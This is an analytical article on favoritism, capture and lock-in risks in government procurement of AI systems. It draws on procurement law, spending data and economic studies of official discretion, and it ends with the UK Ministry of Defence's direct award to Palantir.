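# Favoritism and capture risks in government procurement of AI systems

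## How governments buy AI

Government procurement is the purchase of goods, services and construction by public bodies from outside suppliers. US federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026). A Bloomberg Government projection, quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026), puts the 2026 total above $1 trillion for the first time. Because officials are spending public money, most countries require them to announce what they need, let suppliers compete, and choose the winner by published criteria. These rules exist partly to get a good price and partly to stop officials from giving contracts to firms they favor.

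Governments now buy many forms of AI through their procurement procedures, from office chatbots to software that reads benefit claims or picks out targets in aerial images. These procedures suit AI poorly because a handful of companies build the most capable models, the products change within months, and many agencies have few people who can test what they are buying. A supplier can therefore win or keep public business for reasons that have little to do with merit.

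### The stages of a purchase

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, divides a purchase into the stages before, during and after the award. A finer division makes it easier to see where an unearned advantage can arise.

The purchase begins when an agency defines its need. A supplier that helps write the description can tilt it toward its own product, for instance by having the agency ask for a feature that no other supplier offers. Early contact is legitimate, and officials who know little about AI may learn a lot from it. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 encourages buyers to publish notices of their plans well before a tender. Tracker Intelligence, a company that sells market data to bidders, counted 2 of these notices in the data and AI market in October 2025 and 29 in April 2026. It advised suppliers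 to consider whether to engage "before the specification is written, or after".

Next, officials choose a procedure. US law makes "full and open competition" the default, meaning that every responsible supplier may bid. It allows seven exceptions: a single capable source, unusual urgency, the need to preserve industrial or research capacity, an international agreement, another statute, national security and the public interest. Officials must justify most uses of these exceptions in writing, but they have real discretion over when to invoke them, and a supplier gains a great deal by persuading them that nobody else can do the work. By the Congressional Research Service's count, agencies awarded 35 percent of contract money in fiscal 2025 without full and open competition, and the share has stayed between 31 and 38 percent since 2015. The count treats a contract as competed whenever the record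 lists no exception, and it doesn't measure how many firms bid.

When the agency invites bids, the deadline, who hears about the tender, and the certificates required can all favor some firms over others. A short deadline helps a firm that already knows what is coming. A certificate requirement can serve a good purpose and still reduce the number of eligible bidders. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central buying agency, requires cloud providers to hold a federal security authorization called FedRAMP or to be in the process of getting one, which helps firms that have already been through it. Single bidding, when an open tender draws only one bid, is a common warning sign that something at this stage or earlier deterred other firms.

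Evaluators then compare the bids, usually with a scoring rule that combines price and quality into one number. Whoever sets the weights can decide the result before anyone reads a bid. AI bids are also harder to evaluate because, as officials at the US standards institute, NIST, told GAO, well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. In its guidance, the White House budget office (OMB) asks agencies to run independent evaluations on data the vendor cannot see. Otherwise, a vendor could tune its product to the test.

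When a contract is awarded, the two sides settle the price, duration, maximum value and data ownership. If the buyer forgets a term, it may have to do without it for years. During supervision, the agency checks the work and agrees on changes with the vendor. A change within the contract's original scope needs no new competition, so a firm can bid low and try to recover its margin through later changes. Supervision also depends on what the contract requires. Officials on Maven, a US military program for analyzing imagery, told GAO that without clear requirements they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables.

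When a contract comes up for renewal, the current supplier has an advantage because it knows the users, the data and the true cost of the job. Delays also help it, whoever causes them. If a replacement contract is late, a US agency can cite urgency and give the current supplier a short "bridge contract" without competition, normally for a year at most.

### Routes to a contract

Open tenders, in which any qualified firm may bid, are the standard method of government procurement and are still common for AI in the United States. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. They found that full and open competition, including competitions reserved for groups such as small businesses, was by far the most frequent method, but that agencies had also awarded a significant number of contracts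 without competition.

Buyers in a hurry often use a catalog of pre-approved suppliers. A central agency vets the suppliers and negotiates prices once, and other offices order from the list. The US disaster agency, FEMA, used the General Services Administration's catalog to buy a generative AI tool for drafting parts of local hazard plans. FEMA officials told the Government Accountability Office that an existing contract was the only way to meet their deadlines, but that its terms kept them from requiring the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool. In Britain, where these catalogs are called frameworks, just over a third of AI contracts since 2018 came through one, compared with roughly one in four contracts across the public sector, according to Piggott (2026) in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*. Piggott works for Tussell, which sells procurement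 data.

A multiple-award contract goes to several vendors, who may then receive orders as needs arise. The FBI is using this type of contract for AI hardware, and it revised its request for proposals in August 2026 after answering bidders' questions (Bennet 2026, *FBI Issues Amendment to RFP for AI Hardware Infrastructure*).

An enterprise agreement combines the orders of many offices into one contract with one supplier, up to a spending ceiling. *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* (Host, 2025) includes the US Army's $10 billion agreement with the data software company Palantir. US law does not apply its full-competition requirement to individual orders under umbrella contracts of this general type, so rivals need the chance to compete when the umbrella contract is set up.

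A sole-source award, called a direct award in British and European usage, goes to one supplier without competition. In August 2026 the Pentagon awarded Palantir up to $244 million in sole-source work (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*).

Some US agencies can bypass the normal acquisition rules by signing an other transaction agreement, which Congress created mainly for research and prototypes. The Pentagon did this in July 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to four AI companies, which Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, identified as Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The flexibility can attract firms that would not accept government accounting rules, but GAO has warned that it carries a risk of less accountability and transparency. Transparency has already suffered, since Biddle (2026), in *AI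 Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, had to rely on records that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing.

### The forms in which AI is sold

The simplest purchase is access to a model. The supplier runs the model on its own or a cloud company's computers, and the agency pays per user, at a flat rate, or by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. GSA's *Buy SI* page, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, listed both flat and token-based prices in late November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic gave discounts on tokens, while xAI charged $0.42 per agency until March 2027. GSA also runs USAi, a service that offers several companies' models side by side and passes on the usage costs.

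A platform connects an organization's data, its users and often several AI tools, so daily work comes to run through it. NHS England's £182 million contract with Palantir for a "Federated Data Platform" is an example. A platform is a larger commitment than a model behind a chat window, which can be fairly easy to replace, because switching platforms means moving the data and retraining the staff.

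A custom system is one that a supplier builds for a single agency's task. The US Department of Veterans Affairs paid a vendor to develop software that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. The department dropped the software in January 2023, before it reached production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025), which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts, describes a move from custom systems toward off-the-shelf licenses and central contracts.

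Agencies also acquire AI inside software they already use or have bought for another purpose. When GSA bought a program for tracking building maintenance, for example, the vendor included a customer service chatbot that GSA had not required. Free pilots and academic partnerships work in much the same way. These routes are the easiest for suppliers because no one has defined a need, invited competitors or scored proposals, and staff may already depend on the product by the time a formal purchase comes up.

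### Bribery, favoritism, capture and lock-in

In public debate about AI contracts, people tend to confuse four things. One is bribery, a crime in which an official takes a payment or other benefit in return for a decision.

Favoritism means steering a contract to a supplier for reasons other than price, quality or the stated requirements, and it can be legal. An official who stretches the "only one source" exception for a company that a minister admires may have taken no bribe and broken no law. A preference that the government publishes in advance is different because anyone can read the rule, plan around it or lobby to change it. For example, about 34 percent of the contracts that Denford and colleagues studied went through competitions reserved for small businesses.

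Capture is a lasting state in which a government buyer's decisions regularly serve a supplier because officials have personal links to it, depend on it, or lack the expertise to question it. An investigator might search the buyer's files for years without finding one corrupt decision.

A buyer is locked in when it can change supplier only at high cost. This can happen even when everyone behaves well, and an ordinary omission is enough to start the process. FEMA bought AI analysis of aerial images of disaster damage without securing certain data rights, and its officials later found that they could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners. They would also be unable to share those outputs with a new supplier that needed them.

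A government can depend on an AI vendor it does not favor. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and blacklisted it from federal contracting after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Eight months later, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026) cited media reports that the military was still struggling to remove Anthropic's Claude models from mission-critical systems. By late November, GSA was again listing Claude for all federal agencies. Prosecutors can deal with bribery, but reducing this kind of dependence requires making systems portable.

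### How much governments spend, and with whom

Figures for AI spending can refer to either contract ceilings or obligations, which are very different. A contract's ceiling, or potential value, is the most an agency may order under it. An obligation is money the agency has legally committed. Host's ten largest US defense AI awards of fiscal 2025 have a combined ceiling of $38.3 billion, but the Pentagon is not required to spend that much.

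The most recent US totals come from an analysis that Denford and colleagues published at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, in May 2026. It covers contract records from the data company Leadership Connect with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. For contracts taking effect between September 2023 and March 2026, agencies had committed $7.2 billion, about 8 percent of the potential value of $91.8 billion. Both sums cover the whole period, though the analysis refers at one point to a "2026 budget". *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza on IBM's website, repeats these figures from the same data, so it does not independently confirm them.

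Spending has clearly risen fast, but its growth rate is less certain than its level. The Brookings analysis puts the rise in committed money at 966 percent over the previous batch of contracts, but that batch covered about 20 months and the new one about 30, so the monthly increase is roughly sevenfold. The older counts are also inconsistent, with 489 contracts in the whole 2024 batch but 657 at the Defense Department, which suggests that some of the counts are cumulative.

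Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts only obligations made after AI activity first appears in a contract, and reports $810 million for contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024. Grants, most of them from health and science agencies, add about $5 billion that year, so spending estimates can differ by a factor of seven depending on whether they include grants. Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) cites $5.6 billion committed to AI projects from 2022 to 2024, while Stanford's contract figures for those years total about $1.9 billion.

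Defense accounts for most of the contract value, with 98.9 percent of potential value in the Brookings data and 74 percent of the $810 million that Stanford counted for 2024. It provides only about 2 percent of the grants. Large firms hold most of the value, while 87 percent of suppliers hold only one or two contracts. Dawson and his co-authors name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, none of which makes the leading general-purpose models. Some reported shares represent small sums. Palantir took 40 percent of the Pentagon's unclassified spending through one fast route for commercial technology in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026), but that came to $27 million, of which $19.6 million was a single award.

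In Britain, Piggott counts 554 public AI contracts worth £1.59 billion in 2026 up to October (a chart on the same page has £1.54 billion), already more than in any previous full year. The total since 2018 is £5.2 billion, and ten suppliers hold about two-thirds of it. Microsoft leads with £1.03 billion, nearly all from one supercomputer contract with the Met Office, the national weather service, and Palantir follows with £670 million. Hochtief, a construction group, is fourth, which suggests that a keyword search for AI can pick up a wide range of contracts. An earlier Tussell estimate, reported by Think Digital Partners (2025), found that AI made up only about 2.5 percent of the value of British public contracts for IT services and software from 2018 to 2024.

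These British sums are contract values at the time of award. Stanford's researchers say better figures for Europe are hard to produce because long-term frameworks usually report a maximum value, and public data do not show what agencies later ordered. If Britain's £1.59 billion is comparable to either American figure, it is therefore the $91.8 billion rather than the $7.2 billion.

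## What happens when officials can choose the winner

Officials who buy for a government always have some discretion, if only in how they describe what they need. Since the late 2000s, economists have used changes in procurement rules to measure what officials do with more or less of it. Their results conflict. In Hungary, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria, discretion or political ties were associated with higher prices and weaker suppliers. In Italy and the United States, officials with more freedom often did as well as those under strict rules, and sometimes better. Governments often buy AI through procedures that give officials a lot of discretion, so it matters which results apply better to AI purchases.

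### Why discretion can help or harm

An open auction compares bidders on what they put in writing. An official who has worked with them also knows which firms finish on time, or which send their best engineers to the sales meeting but trainees to do the work. This knowledge is hard to write into a contract and harder to prove in court. Discretion lets a skilled, honest official act on it anyway, and saves the time and expense of running an auction.

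Freedom to choose the winner lets an honest official use what they know about a firm's quality. A biased official can use the same freedom to shut out the better firm and record that its quality was doubtful. Nobody outside the office can easily refute this, because outsiders cannot check that quality.

Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022), in *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, put both officials into one model. An agency faces two bidders with different costs and quality. One is an insider that can offer a bribe. The other is an outsider that cannot, because a law such as the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act binds it. Under strict rules the agency must hold a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest price, and must accept the result whatever the quality. Under discretion it may exclude a bidder on grounds of quality. The agency maximizes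 a weighted average,

w × (social welfare) + (1 − w) × (bribes),

where the weight w rises with public sector capacity, roughly the competence of a country's administration. When w is high, the agency excludes only bad bidders. Discretion then beats rules, since a strict auction would have handed the job to a cheap firm that does poor work. When w is low, the agency sells the exclusion to the insider, and the public is better off with the auction.

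### Active and passive waste

Overpaying doesn't prove favoritism. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) defines active waste as overspending that benefits the official who makes the decision, for example through a bribe. Passive waste brings the official no benefit and typically comes from red tape or poor buying skills. The supplier may profit from either kind, so an auditor can't tell from a high profit margin which one occurred.

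To separate waste that benefits officials from passive waste, the three economists studied what happened when Italy created a national procurement agency. Public bodies could buy standard goods through the agency or stay with their usual suppliers. An official who profits from an overpriced supplier has a reason to stay, while one who overpays out of ignorance or inertia loses nothing by switching. If the bodies that had been paying the most were also the most likely to switch, their waste was probably passive. This was largely the case, and the economists attributed 83 percent of the estimated waste to passive causes.

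In Prat, Bandiera and Valletti's working paper version (2008), central government paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, with local government in between. If autonomy mainly led to corruption, one would expect the more autonomous bodies to pay more. The estimate that 83 percent of waste came from inefficiency rather than corruption covers standard goods in one country, so it shouldn't be applied to fighter jets or software. Still, it suggests that a rule that slows every purchase to stop bribery targets the smaller source of waste and may add to the larger one.

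### Where discretion went with favoritism

In 2011 the Hungarian parliament let agencies skip the open auction for goods and services worth less than 25 million forints, then about $90,000. Below that threshold, an agency could choose which firms to invite, as long as it invited at least three. The agency also set the contract's expected value before choosing the procedure. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that after the reform contract values clustered just below the threshold because buyers were adjusting contracts to avoid auctions.

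*Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the share of contracts agencies awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5 percent to more than half. Just below the line, prices were 9 percent higher relative to expected value than just above it, and the winning firms were about 32 percent less productive. These gaps overstate the effect of discretion, because the agencies that moved their contracts below the line may already have been worse buyers. Szucs used the years before the reform to estimate how many contracts had moved and how they differed from the rest. With that correction, discretion raised prices by 8 percent and lowered the winners' productivity by 12 percent. A second method, which models each agency's choice directly, gave estimates of 6 and 10 percent.

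Agencies want discretion partly for political reasons. When a firm with ties to the governing party took part, they were willing to give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to keep their discretion than when no such firm did. In Szucs's simulations, a low threshold of around 6 million forints, or $21,000, is still better than none, because the worst buyers shrink their contracts to get under it and so waste less money. A weakness of the study is that it judges quality by the winning firm's productivity, which is only an indirect measure of what the government received.

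Political ties can also benefit firms in formally open auctions. Baránek and Titl (2024), in *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, matched people who represent Czech firms to their political affiliations and compared each contract's price with the estimated cost of the job. Favoritism toward connected firms raised the price by 6 percent of that estimate. Their 2020 working paper, which describes the method and covers 2006 to 2018, put the figure at 8 percent. Ties had an effect only while the firm's party held power over the buying office. The effect also held when they compared the same firm selling to the same buyer with and without its party in power, so it's hard to attribute the higher prices simply to connected firms being more expensive.

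Baránek and Titl then examined whether the extra money bought better quality. For construction, they used the text of contract records to link each project to later repairs and calculate its lifetime cost. Connected firms' work was no better and perhaps slightly worse. They found the same overpricing in plain goods such as bricks, where quality hardly varies. A scandal over first-aid kits had prompted them to check such goods. The Czech army had paid more than $56 each for 11,000 kits, when a virtually identical kit that every Czech driver has to carry cost about $13.

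Officials seem to have written the specification to suit one firm, so they seldom needed to restrict the auction. One Czech public university, for example, required the printers it was buying to produce the first page at a particular speed after being switched on. Contracts that went to connected firms had longer, more complicated descriptions and drew fewer bidders.

Suppose engineers estimate a contract at $100 million. The Czech result implies that a connected winner costs the buyer $6 million more than an unconnected one would have. If an unconnected firm would have charged $92 million, the connected firm gets $98 million, and an auditor who compares the price with the estimate sees a $2 million saving. The extra cost can be detected only by comparing many contracts. It is a much smaller share of all spending, because connected firms win only some of the work. Baránek and Titl put the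 cost of favoritism at 0.36 percent of total Czech procurement spending, or $3.6 million for every billion.

A stricter threshold may not affect such firms. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, studied Czech construction contracts before and after reforms in 2012 and 2016 that moved the limits on officials' discretion. Contracts bunched just below the limits both before and after each reform. Final prices fell where a reform reduced discretion, except on contracts that went to politically connected firms, and stayed the same where discretion grew. This fits the printer story, since an open procedure does little good when the specification already describes one firm's product.

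In a broader study of Bulgaria, *Procuring Low Growth*, Fazekas, Poltoratskaya and colleagues (2025) combined 150,000 contracts with company accounts and with data on political ties from asset declarations, sanctions lists and offshore leaks. These ties were through office and ownership; party donations are another channel. Connected firms were 18 to 32 percent more likely to win a contract. In Fazekas and colleagues' 2024 draft, connections raised the chance of winning by 20 to 41 percent in tenders with warning signs, such as a closed procedure or no public notice, but made no difference in competitive tenders.

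Firms that won uncompetitive contracts were overpaid by 9 to 11 percent and earned higher margins, but unlike winners of competitive tenders, they did not become more productive. Fazekas and colleagues estimate that Bulgaria's annual productivity growth would have been 1.63 percent instead of 1.5 percent without favoritism. That estimate depends on many more assumptions than the overpayment figure, so I would put less weight on it.

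### Where discretion did no harm

*The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared Italian public works contracts just above and just below the value at which an open auction became compulsory. Below it, officials could more easily run a restricted auction and decide whom to exclude. This discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, which looks like favoritism, but the observable results were no worse and may have been better. Officials with discretion can reward a firm's good work with repeat business, which they cannot do in an open auction. The finding held after accounting for corruption, social capital and court efficiency in each buyer's region.

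Szucs's work shows a problem with this comparison, which assumes that contracts on either side of the threshold are alike. Officials who want discretion can move a contract across it. *Procurement with Manipulation*, a later study of Italian public works by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial bunching below the thresholds in administrations led by appointed officials, but not in those led by elected ones. The 2018 result may well survive this, but it is less secure than it first looked.

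American evidence also comes from a change in the threshold below which contracting officers can use simplified procedures and work from informal quotations. The government raised it from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal 2011, and Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied the effects. Contracts bunched below the threshold, as in Hungary, and the bunching moved when the threshold did. But contracts under the full rules later had more cost overruns, delays and terminations. Raising the threshold also led to more than 4,000 extra contracts a year, apparently for purchases that the paperwork had discouraged.

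Using a model, Carril estimates that compliance costs $12,800 per contract on average and that officials who share their agency's aims lead 82 percent of purchases. Strict rules therefore limit the good judgment of most officials in order to restrain a few, and Carril calculates that the best threshold for applying them would be $345,000. The remaining 18 percent includes purchases led by officials who are merely wasteful, so it is not a corruption rate.

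Hungarian and American officials both bunched contracts just below a threshold. Szucs has direct evidence of political ties behind the practice in Hungary, while Carril attributes it in the United States to people avoiding forms. Such bunching is a reason to look further, but it proves little by itself.

Wider competition can also worsen contract performance. US defense agencies must publicize certain contract opportunities, and Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, used a jump in that requirement to study the effect of extra bidders. Award prices fell, but cost overruns and delays got worse. Contractors' performance varied widely, so a newcomer's low bid could turn out to be expensive. They don't conclude that agencies should stop advertising, but they estimate that simple adjustments to the rule would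 save a significant amount.

The study closest to AI, *Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller 2021), examines 6,981 US federal contracts for IT and telecommunications, including software, from fiscal 2004 to 2015. Agencies awarded 4,606 of these contracts without competition, although no statute required them to do so. The average contract drew 1.6 bids, compared with the 4.3 that the paper's model predicts for a sealed-bid auction.

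Kang and Miller's explanation for the small number of bidders is mostly innocent. A buyer who can negotiate gets much of the benefit of competition from one or two sellers, and these sellers had similar costs, so finding a third was rarely worth the trouble. They estimate that buyers acted as if opening a contract to competition cost them only $60, which makes a strong wish to protect a favorite unlikely. Still, the model estimates the size of a buyer's preference but not the motive, so it cannot show whether an official was serving the public or private interests.

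### What separates the two groups of results

Capacity accounts for some of the conflict. Bosio and colleagues asked more than 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials in 187 countries about the same hypothetical job, resurfacing 20 kilometers of road for $2.5 million. Overall, stricter laws were not associated with integrity or quality. But consistent with their model, the economists found that stricter laws were associated with better outcomes in low-capacity countries and worse outcomes in high-capacity ones. These are correlations between experts' answers, and the economists acknowledge that they don't have the natural experiments used in other studies.

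Hoekman and Tas (2022), in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes*, applied the same scores for law and practice to 208,346 contracts from 2019 in 33 European countries. Laws again had no clear relation to price. Restrictive practice, meaning that officials exercised little discretion, was associated with higher prices, and the association was about five times as strong in countries with above-average government effectiveness. Hoekman and Tas suggest that strict practice keeps capable officials from excluding low-quality bidders, but that is a strange explanation for higher prices, since such bidders tend to charge less. The study has no measure of quality, so the higher prices might also reflect better products. The results also don't support skipping competition, because open procedures were associated with lower prices, mainly in countries with more effective governments.

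Results also differ within a country, so national capacity can't be the whole explanation. In the Czech Republic, when the European Union helped pay for a contract, national agencies above the local buyer checked the award, and the European Commission could audit it at any time. Political ties raised prices less on those contracts, and in the 2020 version of the study they didn't raise prices at all. Baránek and Titl note that this seems to contradict US studies in which closer oversight made contracts perform worse. But the US rules add forms and procedures to every purchase, while an auditor from another level of government mainly worries officials who have something to hide.

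The studies also measure different things. Carril's study and the one by Coviello and colleagues estimate the average effect of discretion across all officials who have it. Baránek and Titl estimate the effect when the winner has political connections. An average improvement can easily hide favoritism that adds a third of a percent to total spending. Celis Galvez and colleagues studied both effects in the same market and found that limiting discretion lowered prices in general but not where the winner was connected. So it seems quite possible that most officials use discretion well and that it is also the preferred method of those who want to favor particular firms.

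### How far the findings carry to AI

No economist seems to have estimated what favoritism or discretion costs in government purchases of AI. For software, the Kang and Miller data allow a rough comparison, in which competed contracts ended up $9,430 cheaper than uncompeted ones, on an average price of about $364,000. This 2.6 percent difference is small enough to be chance and isn't adjusted for differences between the projects or for political ties. The contracts also predate today's AI products. The literature isn't only about roads, since the Czech data include IT services and the Hungarian study leaves out construction, but the 6 and 8 percent figures are averages over very mixed purchases.

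Most of these studies measure value with something like an engineer's estimate, a record of repairs, or a completion date. Few such measures exist for AI. A language model license has no engineering estimate, a system delivered on time may still give wrong answers, and there is not yet a universal test of quality. In theory, discretion is most useful when a contract can't capture quality, because someone has to use judgment. But favoritism is also easiest to hide then, because an official can say that the favored system did better in a pilot, and a losing bidder has no repair record to cite in response.

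Buyers may also lack the expertise to choose well, even in a country with high general capacity. Bosio and colleagues measure capacity by education levels across a whole country, but an agency in a rich, well-run state may have excellent road engineers and nobody who can evaluate an AI system. The corrupt official in their theoretical model knows which bidder is better and sells the decision, whereas many AI buyers are probably honest but unable to tell which bidder is better. Neither a compulsory auction nor more discretion would give them that knowledge. If the Italian split between active and passive waste is any guide, such buyers lose more through ignorance than through bribery, and the first remedy would be qualified staff and tests of the systems.

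The contracts in these studies are also of a different kind. The Hungarian reform concerned purchases under $90,000, the US threshold was $150,000, and Kang and Miller left out contracts with a potential value of $1 million or more. Carril excluded umbrella contracts, as did Kang and Miller, and Bosio and colleagues excluded framework agreements and direct awards. The US Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir is an umbrella contract. Ministers and generals take an interest in awards of that size, which may bring more scrutiny or more pressure, but these studies don't show which.

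The Czech 6 percent, if used for an AI contract, should apply to the money spent rather than the ceiling. US agencies had committed only about 8 percent of their AI contracts' potential value. At that rate, a $100 million ceiling means roughly $8 million of spending, and 6 percent of that is $480,000. This calculation still covers only favoritism that raises the price. Six percent of xAI's 42-cent price is under three cents, but with offers like that, an official can favor a supplier by choosing whose product the staff get used to.

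The ways officials steer contracts probably carry over to AI procurement better than the percentages do. An official can write a specification around one product with a single line in a tender, such as a requirement that a model accept documents of a length only one company supports. An agency can also keep a pilot small enough to fit under a limit.

These questions are pressing in the United States because the government has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main rule book for purchasing. According to the Niskanen Center's *The hidden cost of simplicity*, the rewrite rests on the idea that shorter rules and more discretion for procurement officers will get better products faster and cheaper. The Washington think tank agrees that the rules badly need streamlining but fears that agencies will buy in increasingly different ways. Carril's results support the change for ordinary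 goods that an officer knows well, but much less so for an AI model that nobody in the office can test.

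## Contracts awarded without competition

An official with enough discretion can choose a supplier without inviting other bids. Governments allow these sole-source awards because some purchases have only one possible supplier and others can't wait. With AI and data software, though, the buyer's own earlier purchases can make one supplier the only practical choice. A sole-source award that is lawful and even sensible today may follow from a small contract that few people examined closely years ago.

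### How a US agency justifies a sole-source award

US contracting officers can award a contract without open competition under one of seven exceptions. By the Congressional Research Service's count, agencies committed almost $271 billion under these exceptions in fiscal 2025, 73 percent of it under "only one responsible source". This exception covers products that only one firm sells, including cases where an agency needs a particular brand. It also covers follow-on contracts with the original supplier of highly specialized equipment, if switching would duplicate costs that competition is unlikely to recover or cause unacceptable delays. Defense agencies can use this follow-on rule for services as well.

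The national security exception applies only when publishing what the agency needs would create a danger, as when the State Department booked hotel rooms in Kyiv during the war. A project does not qualify just because it is classified. The public interest exception requires the head of the agency to decide personally and tell Congress 30 days before the award. The other exceptions cover cases such as keeping a shipyard in business for wartime, following a foreign government's instructions, or buying goods that the law reserves for prison workshops.

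Urgency is the exception that lets officials write the justification after the award. The contract may last only as long as the emergency requires, and the agency must still approach as many firms as is practicable. After a tornado struck Kentucky, the Army Corps of Engineers gave one firm a 100-day contract to clear debris, reasoning that even the fastest competition would take 30 days, and a federal court accepted this. Agencies committed $4.0 billion under the exception in all of fiscal 2025 and $18.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026. The Department of Homeland Security accounted for $16.9 billion of the 2026 total.

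An agency that plans to rely on a single source generally publishes a notice so that other firms can show they could do the work. How useful the notice is depends on how seriously officials take the replies. The Labor Department once gave rivals eight days to respond but signed the contract the day after publishing the notice, and the Government Accountability Office upheld a rival's complaint. In October 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) announced that only Pen-Link, a Nebraska company, could supply an AI tool for searching wiretap, phone and location records. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) reports that rivals had 12 days to send a one-page response.

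Objections can change a procurement plan without changing which company wins. In August 2026, ICE withdrew a proposal to give data analytics work to Thomson Reuters Special Services after hearing from the industry. A month later, the same firm won the five-year, $125 million agreement (Smith, 2026, *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA*). The firm may have been the best choice, or it may have had a head start that competitors could not overcome in a month.

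The justification must describe the need, name the exception, explain why the agency is using it, and conclude that the price is fair and reasonable. It must also report any market research, list the firms that expressed interest, and state what the agency may do to remove barriers to competition before the next purchase. The statement on barriers could help most to prevent lock-in, but officials can meet that requirement with one sentence.

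A more senior official must approve the document as the expected value rises:

| Expected value | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Up to $900,000 | The contracting officer |
| Up to $20 million | The agency's competition advocate, whose job is to challenge barriers to competition |
| Up to $90 million ($150 million for the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard) | The head of the buying office |
| Above that | The agency's senior procurement executive |

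The agency must publish the justification within 14 days after the award, or 30 days if it cited urgency, and may remove the supplier's confidential information. Rivals therefore usually see the full reasoning only after the contract is awarded.

Officials can also lawfully avoid the whole process by placing orders under umbrella contracts, changing existing contracts or using other transaction agreements. They can now use simplified procedures, which have lighter competition rules, to buy commercial products worth up to $9 million. Commercial products include most off-the-shelf AI software.

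### When the existing system is the reason

British and European law address incompatibility more explicitly than US law does. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, a public body may make a direct award when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work and no reasonable alternative exists. It may also make a direct award to its existing supplier to extend or partly replace what it has, if another firm's product would be different or incompatible and would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties" in operation or maintenance. A buyer relying on this second ground doesn't have to show that nobody else makes a comparable product.

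The EU's 2014 procurement directive allows awards without competition on similar grounds but sets tighter limits. Buyers can cite incompatibility only when buying goods, and those contracts should not normally run for more than three years. A buyer who claims that only one firm is technically capable must not have caused this by writing the requirements too narrowly.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in January 2025, in a case about a maintenance contract that the Czech tax administration had given IBM without competition. The administration did so because IBM held the rights to a tax system it had supplied under a contract from the 1990s. The court held that a buyer cannot rely on a supplier's exclusive rights if the buyer is responsible for that exclusivity, and that judges should consider the buyer's conduct over the whole life of the original contract. The ruling concerned exclusive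 rights, but the same reasoning could apply to incompatibility.

Without a limit of this kind, a buyer can justify each award by pointing to the previous one, even if everyone involved is acting honestly. Suppose an agency buys a small data platform. Its staff load their records, build tools on it and connect other software, and security officials approve it for sensitive work. When the contract ends, switching to a rival would mean repeating all of this work, so the agency cites the cost of changing and makes a direct award to the current supplier. If the new contract covers more offices, changing will cost even more next time.

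In *UK5* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence announced a direct award to Palantir worth £240.6 million for three years from April 2026, following an agreement signed in 2022. The ministry wrote that only Palantir could license the architecture on which its data analytics ran. It said a new supplier would have to rebuild that architecture and have it accredited again at the required security levels, staff would need retraining, and military operations and planning already under way would suffer. The ministry signed the contract on 30 December 2025, 13 days after publishing the notice.

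Members of Parliament questioned the award on 10 February 2026, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, said the contract was worth nearly three times the previous one and that the ministry was now "entirely locked" in. The defence minister Luke Pollard did not dispute the figure, but said the agreement covered existing services and uses with a "robust technical justification" and that officials had followed the rules. He added that British data would stay in the United Kingdom under the ministry's control, and that Palantir could not change the underlying system without consent.

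Two members asked about an exit strategy. Pollard replied that the ministry took lock-in very seriously, kept all contracts under review and wanted more British AI companies to supply it, but he described no plan for leaving Palantir. Control over the data protects Britain against misuse of its information, but it does much less to reduce the costs in the ministry's notice, which come from rebuilding, accreditation and training.

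Pollard also pointed to commitments the government had obtained from Palantir, including £1.5 billion of investment in the UK and a European defence headquarters in London. These are not legal grounds for a direct award, even if they are worth having, and other companies might have made similar offers in a competition. Opposition members alleged that Palantir might have been given privileged access by Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, whose consultancy had the company as a client. Pollard said that Mandelson had no influence and that the Defence Secretary alone had made the decision.

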